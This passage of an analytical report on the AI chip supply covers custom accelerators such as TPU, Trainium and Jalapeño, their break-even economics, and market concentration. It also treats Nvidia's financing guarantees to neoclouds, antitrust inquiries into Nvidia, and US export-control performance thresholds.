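| 80% | $24,000 | $6,000 | 83,000 |
| 65% | $19,500 | $1,500 | 333,000 |
| 60% | $18,000 | None | Never |

A delay can make a custom chip unprofitable because Nvidia keeps improving its products. If performance per dollar rises 30% a year, a custom chip that arrives a year late competes with Nvidia chips that do the same work for $23,100. The saving falls from $12,000 to $5,100, and the break-even volume rises from 42,000 to about 98,000. If the chip is two years late, Nvidia chips do the same work for $17,800, and the custom chip cannot break even at any volume. A fast release schedule therefore protects Nvidia from its customers' chips as well as from AMD's. This protection is weaker in a shortage, when suppliers raise prices and performance per dollar improves more slowly.

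Amazon's Trainium2 shows how large the saving can be. On SemiAnalysis's estimate, the chip costs Amazon about $4,000, and it has two thirds of the speed of an H100, which sells for $20,000. The same speed in H100s would cost about $13,300, so Amazon saves about $9,300 a chip and would need some 54,000 chips to recover a $500 million design cost. Anthropic alone uses about 1.3 million. The true saving is smaller, because Amazon could have bought Blackwells instead of H100s and also has to pay for software.

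Each new chip generation costs hundreds of millions of dollars to design, according to Euronext. This is a minor expense for the largest buyers. Anthropic has committed $125.2 billion to a five-year lease of TPUs, about 250 times the cost of designing a chip. A startup that needs 5,000 chips could not recover the design cost, because each chip would have to save it $100,000. Time and skilled engineers are harder for large buyers to get than money. Shan and colleagues point out that Meta and Microsoft have worked on their chips for much longer than OpenAI has, with less success.

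### What the partnerships have delivered

Companies usually announce these projects in gigawatts of planned capacity, and many of the largest numbers refer to 2027 or later.

| Chip | Who shapes the design | Who gets it first | Delivered | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU | Google, including DeepMind, with Broadcom and MediaTek | Google, then Anthropic and other customers | Millions of chips | 3.5 gigawatts for Anthropic from 2027 |
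| Amazon Trainium | Amazon, with input from Anthropic | Mainly Anthropic | About 1.3 million Trainium2 chips for Anthropic | Further growth of the Indiana campus |
| OpenAI Jalapeño | OpenAI, with Broadcom | OpenAI and Microsoft | Engineering samples as of August 2026 | 10 gigawatts by 2029 |
| Microsoft Maia | Microsoft | Microsoft | Tens of thousands of Maia 200s | More than 300,000 Maia 300s in 2027 |
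| Meta MTIA | Meta, with Broadcom | Meta | First of four new chips in production | Fourth chip in late 2027 |
| AMD MI450 | AMD | Meta, OpenAI and Oracle | First deployments due in the second half of 2026 | 6 gigawatts for OpenAI |
| Nvidia Rubin | Nvidia | CoreWeave and the largest clouds | $20 billion of sales in one quarter | Continued ramp in 2027 |

Google's TPUs are the clearest success among these chips. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google holds about a quarter of all the AI compute sold since 2022, and that TPUs supply around three quarters of Google's total. Given a world total of 20 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, those shares put Google's TPUs at nearly 4 million. The other hyperscalers still depend mainly on Nvidia.

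Broadcom will help develop TPUs until at least 2031, according to heise online's *Anthropic wants over 3.5 gigawatts of computing capacity with Google's TPUs*. Google has brought in MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip company, as a second design partner for the eighth generation of TPUs (Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks*). Google said in April 2026 that customers would be able to use the eighth-generation chips later that year, so the TPUs it had delivered by then were older models.

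Google once kept TPUs for itself and its cloud customers. It now also sells whole TPU systems for other companies' data centers and supplies a cloud business it co-owns with the investment firm Blackstone. A Morgan Stanley analyst expects Google to sell 0.3 gigawatts of systems in the second half of 2026 and 3.2 gigawatts in 2027.

Anthropic is the main outside customer for Google's TPUs. In October 2025 it agreed to use up to a million of them, which would bring more than a gigawatt online in 2026. In April 2026 it agreed to several more gigawatts, starting in 2027 (Anthropic, 2026). About 3.5 gigawatts of this will come through Broadcom, nearly twice OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025. But Broadcom told investors that the amount depends on Anthropic's "continued commercial success" (CRN, *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU 'Groundbreaking' Deals To Drive AI Capacity*). Broadcom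 is already delivering the current generation and expected to speed up deliveries in its fourth quarter (Insider Monkey, *Broadcom's Anthropic Ramp Puts Google's TPU Business in a Different Light*).

Amazon and Anthropic have delivered more of what they announced than any pair besides Google and DeepMind. Anthropic said in 2024 that its engineers were working with Amazon's Annapurna Labs on future generations of Trainium. At the end of 2025, the Indiana campus where Anthropic uses these chips had about 750,000 Trainium2 chips, or about 500,000 H100 equivalents. Reports of "500,000 chips" at the campus refer to an earlier count of processors, not H100 equivalents.

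OpenAI has delivered far less so far. It did the core design of its Jalapeño chip itself, while Broadcom contributed specialized chip knowledge, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). Celestica, an electronics manufacturer, helps build the boards and cabinets. OpenAI expected a limited number of systems in 2026 and more in 2027, and had no plans to sell any to outsiders (Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026)). Microsoft is likely to buy 40% of the chips, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil "Jalapeño," a custom chip built for LLM inference*.

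OpenAI's next goal is 100 megawatts of Jalapeño. A cabinet of 128 chips and the cabinet of processors that controls it draw about 160 kilowatts together, so 100 megawatts would power roughly 80,000 chips. That would pass the break-even volume in the first row of the table above, but 100 megawatts is only about 5% of the power OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Jalapeño only runs inference, so OpenAI still has to get its training chips elsewhere.

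Microsoft and Meta have had their own chip programs for years without replacing many Nvidia GPUs. Epoch AI leaves both out of its ownership estimates because they make far fewer chips than Google and Amazon. Microsoft launched Maia 200 in January 2026, but by August it had installed the chip in only two data centers. At the time, it was negotiating with TSMC for capacity to make the chip's successor and trying to win Anthropic as a customer.

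Meta's first new chip, the MTIA 300, trains the systems that rank posts and advertisements. It doesn't directly add computing power for Meta's frontier models, but it could free GPUs that now train those ranking systems. Meta designed its later chips for generative AI.

AMD sells the same family of chips to several developers. OpenAI's agreement covers 6 gigawatts over several generations, starting with the MI450 in the second half of 2026, and includes the right to buy AMD shares (Converge Digest). Meta planned the first gigawatt-sized MI450 installation for the same period, and Oracle planned to begin with 50,000 chips. In July, Anthropic agreed to buy up to 2 gigawatts (SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026)). These customers can influence AMD's plans, but AMD chooses a design it can sell to all of them.

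Nvidia does its own co-design across a whole data center. It developed six chips together for the Rubin generation: the GPU, the Vera processor, a switch that links GPUs within a cabinet, two networking chips and an Ethernet switch for connecting cabinets. Nvidia doesn't know its customers' unreleased models as well as they do, but it sees many companies' needs and can spread the design cost over millions of GPUs.

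Anthropic also wants its own chip. In August 2026 it confirmed that it was hiring engineers to design chips and models together, but gave no date for the chip (WDEZ). It has talked with Samsung about manufacturing (Liu, *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*) and has also held talks about buying the chip startup MatX. If Anthropic took as long as OpenAI, it would first use its chip in early 2029 and reach full volume in 2030, though buying MatX could shorten that.

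### Do custom chips add to the total supply?

A custom chip may just replace an Nvidia GPU, because a new design doesn't create more memory or factory space. It adds to the world's useful compute if it gets more work out of those scarce inputs or uses inputs that Nvidia doesn't.

On peak speed per gigabyte of memory, Google's TPU 8t is slightly ahead of Blackwell and the TPU 8i is behind it, while Rubin is far ahead of both:

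| Chip | Peak 4-bit speed (petaflops, dense) | HBM | Petaflops per 1,000 GB of HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell | 10 | 192 GB | 52 |
| Google TPU 8t | 12.6 | 216 GB | 58 |
| Google TPU 8i | 10.1 | 288 GB | 35 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 35 | About 288 GB | About 122 |

Rubin needs the newer HBM4 while TPUs still use an older type of memory, so TPUs can use memory that wouldn't help Nvidia make more Rubins in the short run. If memory makers could supply either chip equally well, moving a gigabyte from Rubin to the TPU 8t would halve the arithmetic that gigabyte supports. Peak speed understates the TPU 8i's usefulness, because Google designed it for work that depends more on moving data than on arithmetic.

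Jalapeño uses HBM4, which Shan and colleagues think probably comes from Samsung. OpenAI will therefore compete directly for the memory whose shortage led Nomura to cut its Rubin forecast.

A chip designed with an AI developer may get more work from each logic die. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that Jalapeño did about 1.5 times as much work per watt as Blackwell Ultra on Kimi K2.5, a model with a trillion parameters. The comparison uses rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño and 1,400 for Blackwell Ultra, so one Jalapeño did about 77% as much work as one Blackwell Ultra. But Jalapeño has one large logic die and Blackwell Ultra has two, so Jalapeño did about 1.5 times as much work per die.

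Rubin is the fairer comparison because TSMC makes it on the same 3-nanometer process as Jalapeño. A Rubin die has about 30% more peak 4-bit speed than a Jalapeño die, but Shan and colleagues found that Jalapeño produced more text per megawatt than the best public Rubin results, and about the same per dollar. Rubin's results also benefited from speculative decoding, which lets a model produce several tokens in one step, while Jalapeño's did not use it. However, OpenAI supplied the numbers, and the test used single requests of moderate length. Agents' long, repeated exchanges, which now make up much of the work, are harder to serve.

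More work per watt matters a great deal to a company that is short of electricity, as OpenAI currently is. OpenAI can serve more users from the same building with Jalapeño chips, even if each one made means one fewer Nvidia GPU is made. The gain is smaller for a company that has spare power but can't get chips.

Custom chips could also bring more factories into AI chip production. If Samsung makes Anthropic's chip, the wafers will come from outside TSMC, though the chip will still need HBM. So far, TSMC makes almost all custom accelerators. These chips have affected supply mainly by giving Google and Amazon a larger share of the same components, and to a lesser extent by making better use of each component. They also save money, which lets buyers get more chips when budget is the limit.

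### Bargaining power against Nvidia

A company with its own chips can threaten to buy fewer GPUs. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta have all told investors that they commit to land and power years ahead but buy chips only months before a data center opens. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, said the company could slow chip purchases if demand changed. The threat is most believable from Google, which can fill a building with TPUs. A company without a good alternative may just lose its place in Nvidia's queue if it delays its order.

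Nvidia's results show little damage from custom chips so far. Its gross margin is still about 75%, and the fall it expects comes from memory prices. TechSoda's *Anthropic Explores Custom 2nm AI Chip with Samsung* cites estimates from The Information that Nvidia's share of the AI chip market has risen to about 74% despite the custom projects.

These figures don't prove that custom chips have no effect on prices. Nvidia may charge less than buyers would pay partly because it fears pushing them toward their own chips. During a shortage, alternatives can put only limited pressure on Nvidia's prices, because Google can't offer customers TPUs it doesn't have. If Nvidia's margin falls much faster than its costs explain once supply catches up, custom chips will probably be part of the reason.

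The benefits may also go to the design partner instead of the developer. Broadcom's margins are lower than Nvidia's but still high. Broadcom supplies Anthropic and has also agreed to lend it up to $42 billion toward the TPU lease. According to Dina (2026), in *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*, Anthropic warned investors that this creates possible conflicts of interest. It also warned that Broadcom's decisions on prices and hardware could limit how much computing power it can buy. Google has some protection from the same problem because it chose MediaTek as a second partner.

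Anthropic also protects itself by using several suppliers. It uses chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia, has signed with AMD, and has reportedly discussed renting Microsoft's. It can move some work to whichever chip is cheapest, and each supplier knows this. OpenAI is also diversifying, adding AMD's GPUs, its own chip and large inference chips from the startup Cerebras to the Nvidia chips it uses.

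### Lock-in and the hardware lottery

Using several types of chip is expensive because programmers have to adapt a model to each one. Developers have written GPU programs in Nvidia's CUDA software since 2007, which has long discouraged them from switching to other companies' chips. A developer that rewrites its kernels for Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium can find it just as hard to switch away from those.

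Switching between chips is getting easier. Gupta and Mugazambi describe a preview version of TPU support for PyTorch, the most widely used framework for building AI models, that lets developers run existing models on TPUs without rewriting them. AI can also help by writing kernels for a new chip. OpenAI used its Codex coding agent to get three publicly available models running fast on the Jalapeño chip within two months, although it hadn't planned to run them on that chip. For selected parts of one model, the AI's kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as kernels written by human experts.

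Shan and colleagues suggest that this may end CUDA's advantage. That seems right for frontier developers, which have strong coding models and skilled chip engineers, but it is too early to say for everyone else. OpenAI designed Jalapeño to be easy for AI to program. A company with an older chip and a weaker coding model may need much longer, and each new family of models still requires new kernels.

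Contracts can keep a developer on one kind of chip even if its software can run on others. Anthropic's TPU lease averages $25 billion a year, more than 60% of its annualized spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Some kinds of default would make much of the lease due at once. If a much better chip appears in 2028, Anthropic will have to keep paying for its TPUs while it buys the new one.

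Co-design could also narrow the kinds of AI that researchers try. The computer scientist Sara Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" in a 2020 essay for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, even if another idea is better. Researchers knew how to train neural networks by the 1980s, for example, but had to wait decades for GPUs that made large ones practical. Hooker worried that specialized chips would make it even more costly to try ideas that don't suit them.

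Consider a new model design that needs 30% fewer operations than today's. Suppose current models achieve 40% of a chip's peak speed, but the new one achieves only 20% because the chip's memory and network don't suit it:

time for the new design ÷ time for the current design = (0.7 ÷ 0.20) ÷ (1 ÷ 0.40) = 1.4

The new model design takes 40% longer, so a developer may drop it. Chip designers then see no demand for it and build the next generation of chips around current models again. Because chips have a lead time of two to four years, this can keep a good idea at a disadvantage for a long time.

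Better software can solve only part of the problem. If an AI agent wrote kernels that raised the new design to 35% of peak, the ratio would fall to 0.8 and the new design would have the advantage. But no kernel can add a missing network link or more memory beside the processor. Moving a familiar model from one chip to another is also easier than running an unfamiliar one well. The three models that OpenAI tested are all mixture-of-experts transformers, the type the industry now designs its chips for.

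Some chips favor current model designs more than others. TPUs and Trainium multiply numbers in very large blocks and waste work when a model's dimensions don't fit those blocks. Jalapeño supports smaller blocks, which should make it less sensitive to a model's exact shape. Researchers with an unusual idea are more likely to find suitable hardware when there are more types of chip, but only if those outside the companies that own the chips can rent them. Google rents TPUs to anyone who can pay and get capacity, but OpenAI doesn't plan to sell Jalapeño.

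## How supply decisions affect competition

Most AI developers depend on chips that other companies design and own. This gives suppliers more power over developers who have fewer alternatives.

### Who designs, owns and uses the chips

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally among ten companies scores 1,000. Under the US government's 2023 merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

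Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025 imply that Nvidia designed about 66% of the world's AI computing power, Google 20% and Amazon 5%. If AMD and Huawei split the rest evenly, the index for chip designers is:

66² + 20² + 5² + 4.5² + 4.5² ≈ 4,800

| Level | Largest share | Combined share of five companies | Approximate HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing chips | Nvidia, 66% | Nearly 100% | 4,800 |
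| Owning chips | Google, 25% | 71% (US hyperscalers) | 1,200–1,400 |
| Using compute | OpenAI, 11% | 38% (frontier developers) | At least 300 |

Epoch AI found that the combined share of the five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) rose from 63% in the first quarter of 2024 to 71%. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That figure excludes smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent abroad.

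Chip users look the least concentrated, but this depends on which users one counts. A customer who needs a frontier model can choose among only a few developers. If one counts only the five largest frontier developers, their shares of compute give a concentration index of about 2,200.

Ownership of new Nvidia chips may soon become less concentrated. According to EconoTimes, Nomura thinks SpaceX and the neoclouds could take 55% to 60% of the 75,000 Nvidia cabinets it expects in 2027, or 41,000 to 45,000. If those cabinets all hold Rubin GPUs, they would add 26 to 29 million H100 equivalents, more than the world's total stock at the end of 2025.

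The hyperscalers' share of the stock would fall more slowly, because they also add their own chips. Suppose they still own 71% at the end of 2026, and in 2027 they get the rest of Nvidia's cabinets and all the custom chips. If Nvidia makes 70% of that year's new computing power, the hyperscalers' share would fall to about 65%.

The forecast relies on SpaceX's plan to grow from about 3 gigawatts to more than 13 in one year, which may be too ambitious. The use of computing capacity would also spread out less than its ownership, because SpaceX and the neoclouds rent much of their capacity to the largest AI companies.

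### How chip buyers raise the money

Most neoclouds can't pay for their chips out of their income. In the first quarter of 2026, CoreWeave spent $7.7 billion on chips, buildings and equipment, but its operations brought in only $3.0 billion of cash, according to Kindig. It owed $24.9 billion at the end of the quarter, and interest equaled 26% of its revenue.

Nvidia helps some of these customers by buying their shares. It recently invested $2 billion in each of two neoclouds, CoreWeave and Nebius. The investment in CoreWeave is only about 6% of the roughly $33 billion the company plans to spend in 2026, but lenders will add to it. According to *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026), loans usually cover 70% to 80% of a project's value.

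If Nvidia invests $2 billion of equity in a customer and lenders provide 80% of the customer's funding, the customer can spend $10 billion. If 70% of that goes to Nvidia, Nvidia gets $7 billion of revenue and, at its 75% margin, about $5 billion of gross profit. It also still owns the shares. Critics call this circular financing because the supplier's money comes back to it as sales, though in this example $8 billion of the $10 billion comes from lenders.

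For a chip-backed loan, the lender takes the chips and the rental contract as security. It then checks how easily the rent will cover the payments:

coverage = yearly cash after running costs ÷ yearly interest and repayments

Banks want a project's annual cash flow to be at least 1.3 times its debt payments, so a project with $130 million of cash a year can support payments of up to $100 million. CoreWeave paid 5.9% interest on its loan backed by Meta's contract, compared with about 10% on its unsecured bonds. Nishball and colleagues calculate that borrowing at 10% instead of 5.6% would cut a neocloud's pre-tax margin from 14.8% to 5.4%.

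These loans become riskier when chips improve faster. Suppose a lender funds 80% of a chip's price and the borrower repays it in five equal yearly installments. After two years the borrower still owes 48% of the price. If performance per dollar improves 30% a year, the same computing power then costs 59% of the original price, so the chip is still worth more than the debt. If it improves more than about 44% a year, the chip is worth less than the debt.

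### Nvidia's guarantees

Lenders usually want a cloud company to have a five-year contract with a renter that has a strong credit rating. Nvidia can take that renter's place by promising to rent whatever capacity the cloud company can't rent to others. Its promise to CoreWeave was initially worth $6.3 billion and runs until April 2032. By October 2026, Nvidia had put more than $170 billion at risk for neoclouds, according to The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds*.

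Sharon AI, an Australian neocloud, announced one of these deals in June 2026. It plans to buy up to 40,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with a six-year rent guarantee worth $4.88 billion, or about $2.33 per GPU-hour. Sharon AI pays Nvidia with money from lenders and shareholders, then repays the lenders from customers' rent. If the rent exceeds the guaranteed level, Nvidia takes part of the difference.

The companies haven't published the yearly terms, but Nishball and colleagues give an example with an average guarantee of $2.36. In the first year, Nvidia guarantees $3.68 per GPU-hour and takes 40% of any rent above that. With 40,000 GPUs in constant use, the first year would look like this:

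| Market rent per GPU-hour | Cloud company receives | Nvidia gains or loses |
|---|---|---|
| $6.75 | $1.93 billion | Gains $430 million |
| $5.00 | $1.57 billion | Gains $185 million |
| $3.00 | $1.29 billion | Loses $240 million |
| No renters at any price | $1.29 billion | Loses $1.29 billion |

The third row assumes that Nvidia rents the chips at $3.68 and sublets them at $3.00. The market rent would have to fall 45% from $6.75 before Nvidia lost anything. If Nvidia did have to pay, the cloud company could still repay its loan but would make little or no profit.

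Nvidia has also agreed to guarantee leases. OpenAI, which has no investment-grade credit rating, wants a 10-gigawatt data center in Ohio that will cost more than $500 billion, including chips. Nvidia first discussed a $250 billion guarantee but cut it to less than $120 billion because investors worried about the risk, according to *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes* (Dina, 2026). By late August, Nvidia had agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion and had helped arrange $500 billion of financing for its customers from American financial institutions (The American Bazaar, *Nvidia pauses AI cloud financing deals amid control, antitrust concerns*, 2026).

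### AMD's warrants for OpenAI

AMD rewards OpenAI with shares for buying its chips. Under their October 2025 agreement, OpenAI can buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for one cent each. It earns these rights, known as warrants, in stages as its purchases of AMD's chips grow from 1 to 6 gigawatts. AMD's share price also has to reach a series of targets, the last of which is $600.

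OpenAI pays AMD cash for the chips and can recover some of it by selling the AMD shares it earns. Suppose it has spent $60 billion on chips and earned 80 million shares, which trade at $300 each. The shares are worth $24 billion, so OpenAI has in effect received a 40% discount. AMD's other shareholders pay for the discount, because they own a smaller part of the company.

AMD gives up shares only after OpenAI buys chips, so it doesn't lose money on this deal if OpenAI's demand disappears. But Nishball and colleagues report that AMD does take that kind of risk with other customers, offering to rent back unsold capacity from Amazon, Oracle and several neoclouds if they buy more of its GPUs.

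### Does this broaden access or inflate demand?

The best argument for Nvidia's guarantees is that they help customers whom lenders would otherwise ignore. Many startups want chips for less than a year, and companies that run AI models for others often refuse to sign for longer. In mid-2026, Nishball and colleagues knew of only a few neoclouds that still offered one-year contracts, and some of those demanded full payment in advance. A neocloud with Nvidia's guarantee can accept short contracts because its loan doesn't depend on one large renter. Nishball and colleagues work for SemiAnalysis, which sells advice to lenders in this market, so they have an interest in the market's growth.

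Because neoclouds don't design competing chips, the guarantees could make ownership of chips less concentrated while protecting Nvidia's own position among designers.

The guarantees could also give Nvidia a say in who uses its chips after it has sold them. Nishball and colleagues wrote in July that neoclouds with a guarantee were free to choose their customers. But The American Bazaar, citing Reuters, reports that Nvidia told some neoclouds to rent only to customers it had approved, and that it preferred several small AI companies to one large one. Some cloud companies objected, and Nvidia's own employees worried about antitrust scrutiny. Nvidia paused some of the deals in August, though it said the program was still in place.

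The access argument supports a preference for small renters. But if Nvidia can approve renters, it can also reject a developer that is moving its work to TPUs. There is no public evidence that it has done so.

Critics worry most that Nvidia is creating part of the demand it reports. A guaranteed sale still puts working chips in a data center, so it adds to the world's compute. But suppliers and investors may take it as a sign of what AI customers will pay for, and build factories to match. Rents well above the guaranteed level suggest that most of the demand in 2026 was real. The fall in rents that November was much too small to trigger guarantees like the one in the example.

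Nvidia's commitments could all lead to losses at once. If the $170 billion consisted entirely of six-year guarantees and neoclouds used all of them, Nvidia would pay about $28 billion a year. It could easily afford that today, with gross profit of about $87 billion in a single quarter. But neoclouds would need the guarantees just when Nvidia's chip sales were falling, its shares in neoclouds were losing value and it still owed suppliers for $390 billion of parts and capacity. Lenders would also lose money on loans without guarantees. Nishball and colleagues expect AI debt to exceed $7 trillion by 2029, so such losses could spread well beyond the chip industry.

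Neoclouds that depend on Nvidia for chips, equity and guarantees also have a strong reason to stay loyal, even if no contract requires it. AMD can compete for them with its own guarantees, but it has far less money to risk.

### How a chip supplier could break competition law

A large market share isn't illegal in itself. Competition law instead restricts what a dominant company can do to keep or extend its position.

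Tying means making customers buy one product to get another. Nvidia would be tying if it sold GPUs only to buyers who also took its networking equipment. It could achieve the same result without requiring this if buyers believed that ordering a whole cabinet, with networking included, would get them GPUs sooner. Nvidia would argue that GPUs and networks work better when one company designs them together, which is often true. A regulator would therefore want to know whether buyers can get the GPUs alone, on similar terms and just as quickly.

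A loyalty rebate gives customers a discount if they buy all or most of what they need from one supplier. Suppose a cloud company needs 100,000 chips, and 80,000 of them have to be Nvidia's because its customers use Nvidia's software. A rival can compete only for the other 20,000. Nvidia charges $30,000 a chip, but takes 5% off the whole order if the buyer gets all 100,000 from Nvidia:

all from Nvidia: 100,000 × $28,500 = $2.85 billion

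80,000 from Nvidia: 80,000 × $30,000 = $2.40 billion

The rival has to charge less than $450 million for its 20,000 chips, or $22,500 each. A 5% discount from Nvidia therefore forces the rival to undercut Nvidia's normal price by more than 25%.

In a shortage, the fear of losing a place in the queue can discourage buyers from going to a rival even more effectively than a discount. At September 2026 rents, an H100 earned about $5,000 in three months after running costs. A buyer that expected Nvidia to delay its 80,000 chips by three months as punishment for buying elsewhere would therefore expect to lose $400 million. The rival would have to cut its price by $20,000 per chip to compensate, even if Nvidia had never made an explicit threat.

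Supply is discriminatory when a supplier gives similar customers different prices or delivery times without a good reason. It harms competition if the disadvantaged customer then loses business to the favored one. For example, a cloud company that gets each new chip six months after its rivals may lose the developers who want the chip most.

Foreclosure means cutting competitors off from the customers or inputs they need. A chip supplier could do this by reserving scarce memory and packaging, or by buying stakes in so many cloud providers that rivals have too few left to sell to. It could also buy a company that its rivals rely on to reach customers.

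### The inquiries into Nvidia

The US Justice Department has been investigating Nvidia since the Biden administration. *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes an inquiry into Nvidia's acquisitions, its stakes in other companies and how it sells chips, including whether it pressured buyers. The inquiry was still active in November 2026, with no sign of plans for criminal charges, according to a Semafor report summarized by DoNews.

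Nvidia agreed in September to buy Hugging Face, the main website where developers share open AI models. Officials are asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of an important way to distribute AI and let it hurt its rivals. Nvidia has promised to keep the site open and expects to complete the deal in the first half of 2027.

The other deal involved Groq, a startup that designs inference chips. Nvidia paid $20 billion to license Groq's technology and hired its top executives, but didn't buy the company. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* that Justice Department officials are examining whether Nvidia chose this structure to avoid a merger review.

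France may be the first to reach a decision. Its competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, raided Nvidia's local offices in September 2023. In June 2024 it published an opinion on competition in generative AI, which France later described in a note to the OECD's *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). The authority listed possible risks from chip suppliers, including price fixing, limits on production, unfair contract terms and discrimination, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Nvidia could face antitrust charges in France*. These were general concerns, and the authority hadn't found that Nvidia had engaged in any of these practices.

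The French competition authority's case against Nvidia focuses on developers' dependence on CUDA and Nvidia's investments in cloud providers such as CoreWeave, according to The Next Web's *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says* (2026). In July 2026 the authority said it had almost finished investigating. This won't necessarily lead to penalties, according to Reuters' *French competition authority's Nvidia probe nearing end*. Investigators must first decide whether to bring formal charges. If they do, Nvidia could respond in writing and at a hearing before a separate panel decides the case.

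The maximum fine is 10% of worldwide yearly revenue. Nvidia's revenue for the three quarters ending in January 2027 should be about $342 billion, so the maximum based on a full year's revenue would be well over $34 billion. The panel could also order Nvidia to change its behavior, or accept binding promises from the company instead of fining it. An order about how Nvidia allocates chips would probably affect the pace of AI progress more than a fine would.

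China's market regulator said in September 2025 that its preliminary investigation had found Nvidia in violation of the country's antimonopoly law. The case concerns Nvidia's 2020 purchase of the networking company Mellanox, which China had approved on the condition that Nvidia didn't force customers to buy GPUs and networking equipment together. The regulator said it would investigate further.

Less is public about the EU's inquiry. Nvidia disclosed in 2023 that regulators in the EU, China and France had sent it requests, according to BTW Media's *Nvidia set to face French antitrust charges*.

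Nvidia says that it follows competition rules and wins customers on the merits of its technology. Jensen Huang says the company fills orders in sequence unless a customer isn't ready, which also responds to claims of favoritism.

Regulators are increasingly interested in AI's inputs as a whole. In its annual report, the Autorité de la concurrence (2026) warned that a few companies' control of computing power, data and other resources could have a lasting effect on AI markets. It co-hosted a meeting of G7 competition authorities on these inputs in Paris on December 4 (Autorité de la concurrence, *La France accueille le Sommet des autorités de concurrence du G7*, 2026).

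### How to tell favoritism from ordinary rationing

Any way of rationing chips leaves some buyers waiting, so a long wait alone doesn't show unfair treatment. Investigators would need to know when each buyer ordered, when its data center was ready and when its chips arrived. Take three clouds that order the same number of chips in January:

| Cloud | Site ready | Chips arrive | Buys chips from Nvidia's rivals |
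|---|---|---|---|
| A | June | June | No |
| B | September | September | No |
| C | June | September | Yes |

Cloud B's site wasn't ready, so its wait fits Nvidia's stated rule. Cloud C's wait doesn't fit the rule, but a missing part could explain a single case. If clouds like C waited longer across hundreds of orders, chance would be unlikely to explain the difference.

Nvidia owns shares in CoreWeave, but CoreWeave also installs chips unusually fast, so either could explain its early access. A better test would compare clouds that install chips equally fast but differ in whether Nvidia owns shares in them.

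If a cloud provider's waits grew longer after it ordered AMD chips, while similar providers' waits didn't, that would suggest punishment. Internal messages linking deliveries to a customer's other purchases would be stronger evidence.

Public evidence weakly suggests that Nvidia does not punish customers for making competing chips. Google and Amazon, which make the most successful ones, each accounted for a slightly larger share of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025. However, they may have ordered far more than they received, and only Nvidia and its customers know whether they did.

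If supply catches up with demand, favoritism should become easier to detect, because Nvidia will no longer need to ration its chips. A shortage could then no longer explain why a customer that also buys rival chips waits longer or pays more than similar customers.

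## How governments direct where chips go

Export law already restricts who can buy Nvidia's chips, and competition law may one day limit how Nvidia treats the buyers waiting for them. Since October 2022 the US government has required licenses to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. In November 2026 it extended the controls to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. A supplier now has to find out who will use a chip before shipping it, and may have to sell it to someone else.

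### Which chips need a license

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, rates chips by their total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak speed (trillions of operations per second) × bits per number

BIS calculates TPP from the chip's speed without sparsity, using the number format that gives the highest result. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 2,000 × 8, or 16,000. BIS also looks at performance density, which is TPP divided by die area in square millimeters. Without this second test, a supplier could sell many small chips that each fall below the TPP limit.

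According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the strictest controls apply to chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or of at least 1,600 if their density is 5.92 or more. A milder tier starts at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 with a density of 3.2. Nvidia designed the H20 for China to stay just under the milder tier, with a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9. In April 2025, the US government began requiring a license for it anyway.

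The original 2022 rule was easier to design around. It covered only chips that had both a high TPP and fast links to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the links without slowing the chips' AI calculations and sold the results to China as the A800 and H800. BIS revised the rule in 2023 so that slower links no longer exempted a chip.

### From 23.6 times to 3.54 times

Del Sozzo and colleagues estimated how far these rules hold buyers back by dividing the TPP of the best chip available in the US by that of the best chip Nvidia could export. The American chip was the B300 (Blackwell Ultra). Under the January 2025 rules, the best exportable chip was the H20. In December 2025 the US agreed to let approved customers buy the H200 if the government received 25% of the sale, and the researchers recalculated the gap with that chip:

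| Chip | Approximate TPP | B300's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| B300 | 56,000 | None |
| H200 | 15,800 | 3.54× |
| H20 | 2,370 | 23.6× |

The 2022 rule also left a gap of 3.54 times, because the H800 it allowed has the same peak speed as the H200.

These ratios depend on the B300's 4-bit speed. In H100 equivalents, which use 8-bit speed, the gap shrinks from about 17 times to 2.5 times. TPP also ignores memory, and the H20 has more memory than an H100, so TPP understates its inference performance. The researchers estimate the gap per dollar at 5.16 times with the H20 and 2.57 times with the H200. They assume that the controls work and that no company outside US control sells a comparable chip.

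The gap between restricted buyers and everyone else has already widened again because Nvidia released a new generation, Rubin. Its total processing performance (TPP) is about 140,000, nearly nine times the H200's. If a government permits one particular chip and doesn't update its list, each new release puts restricted buyers further behind.

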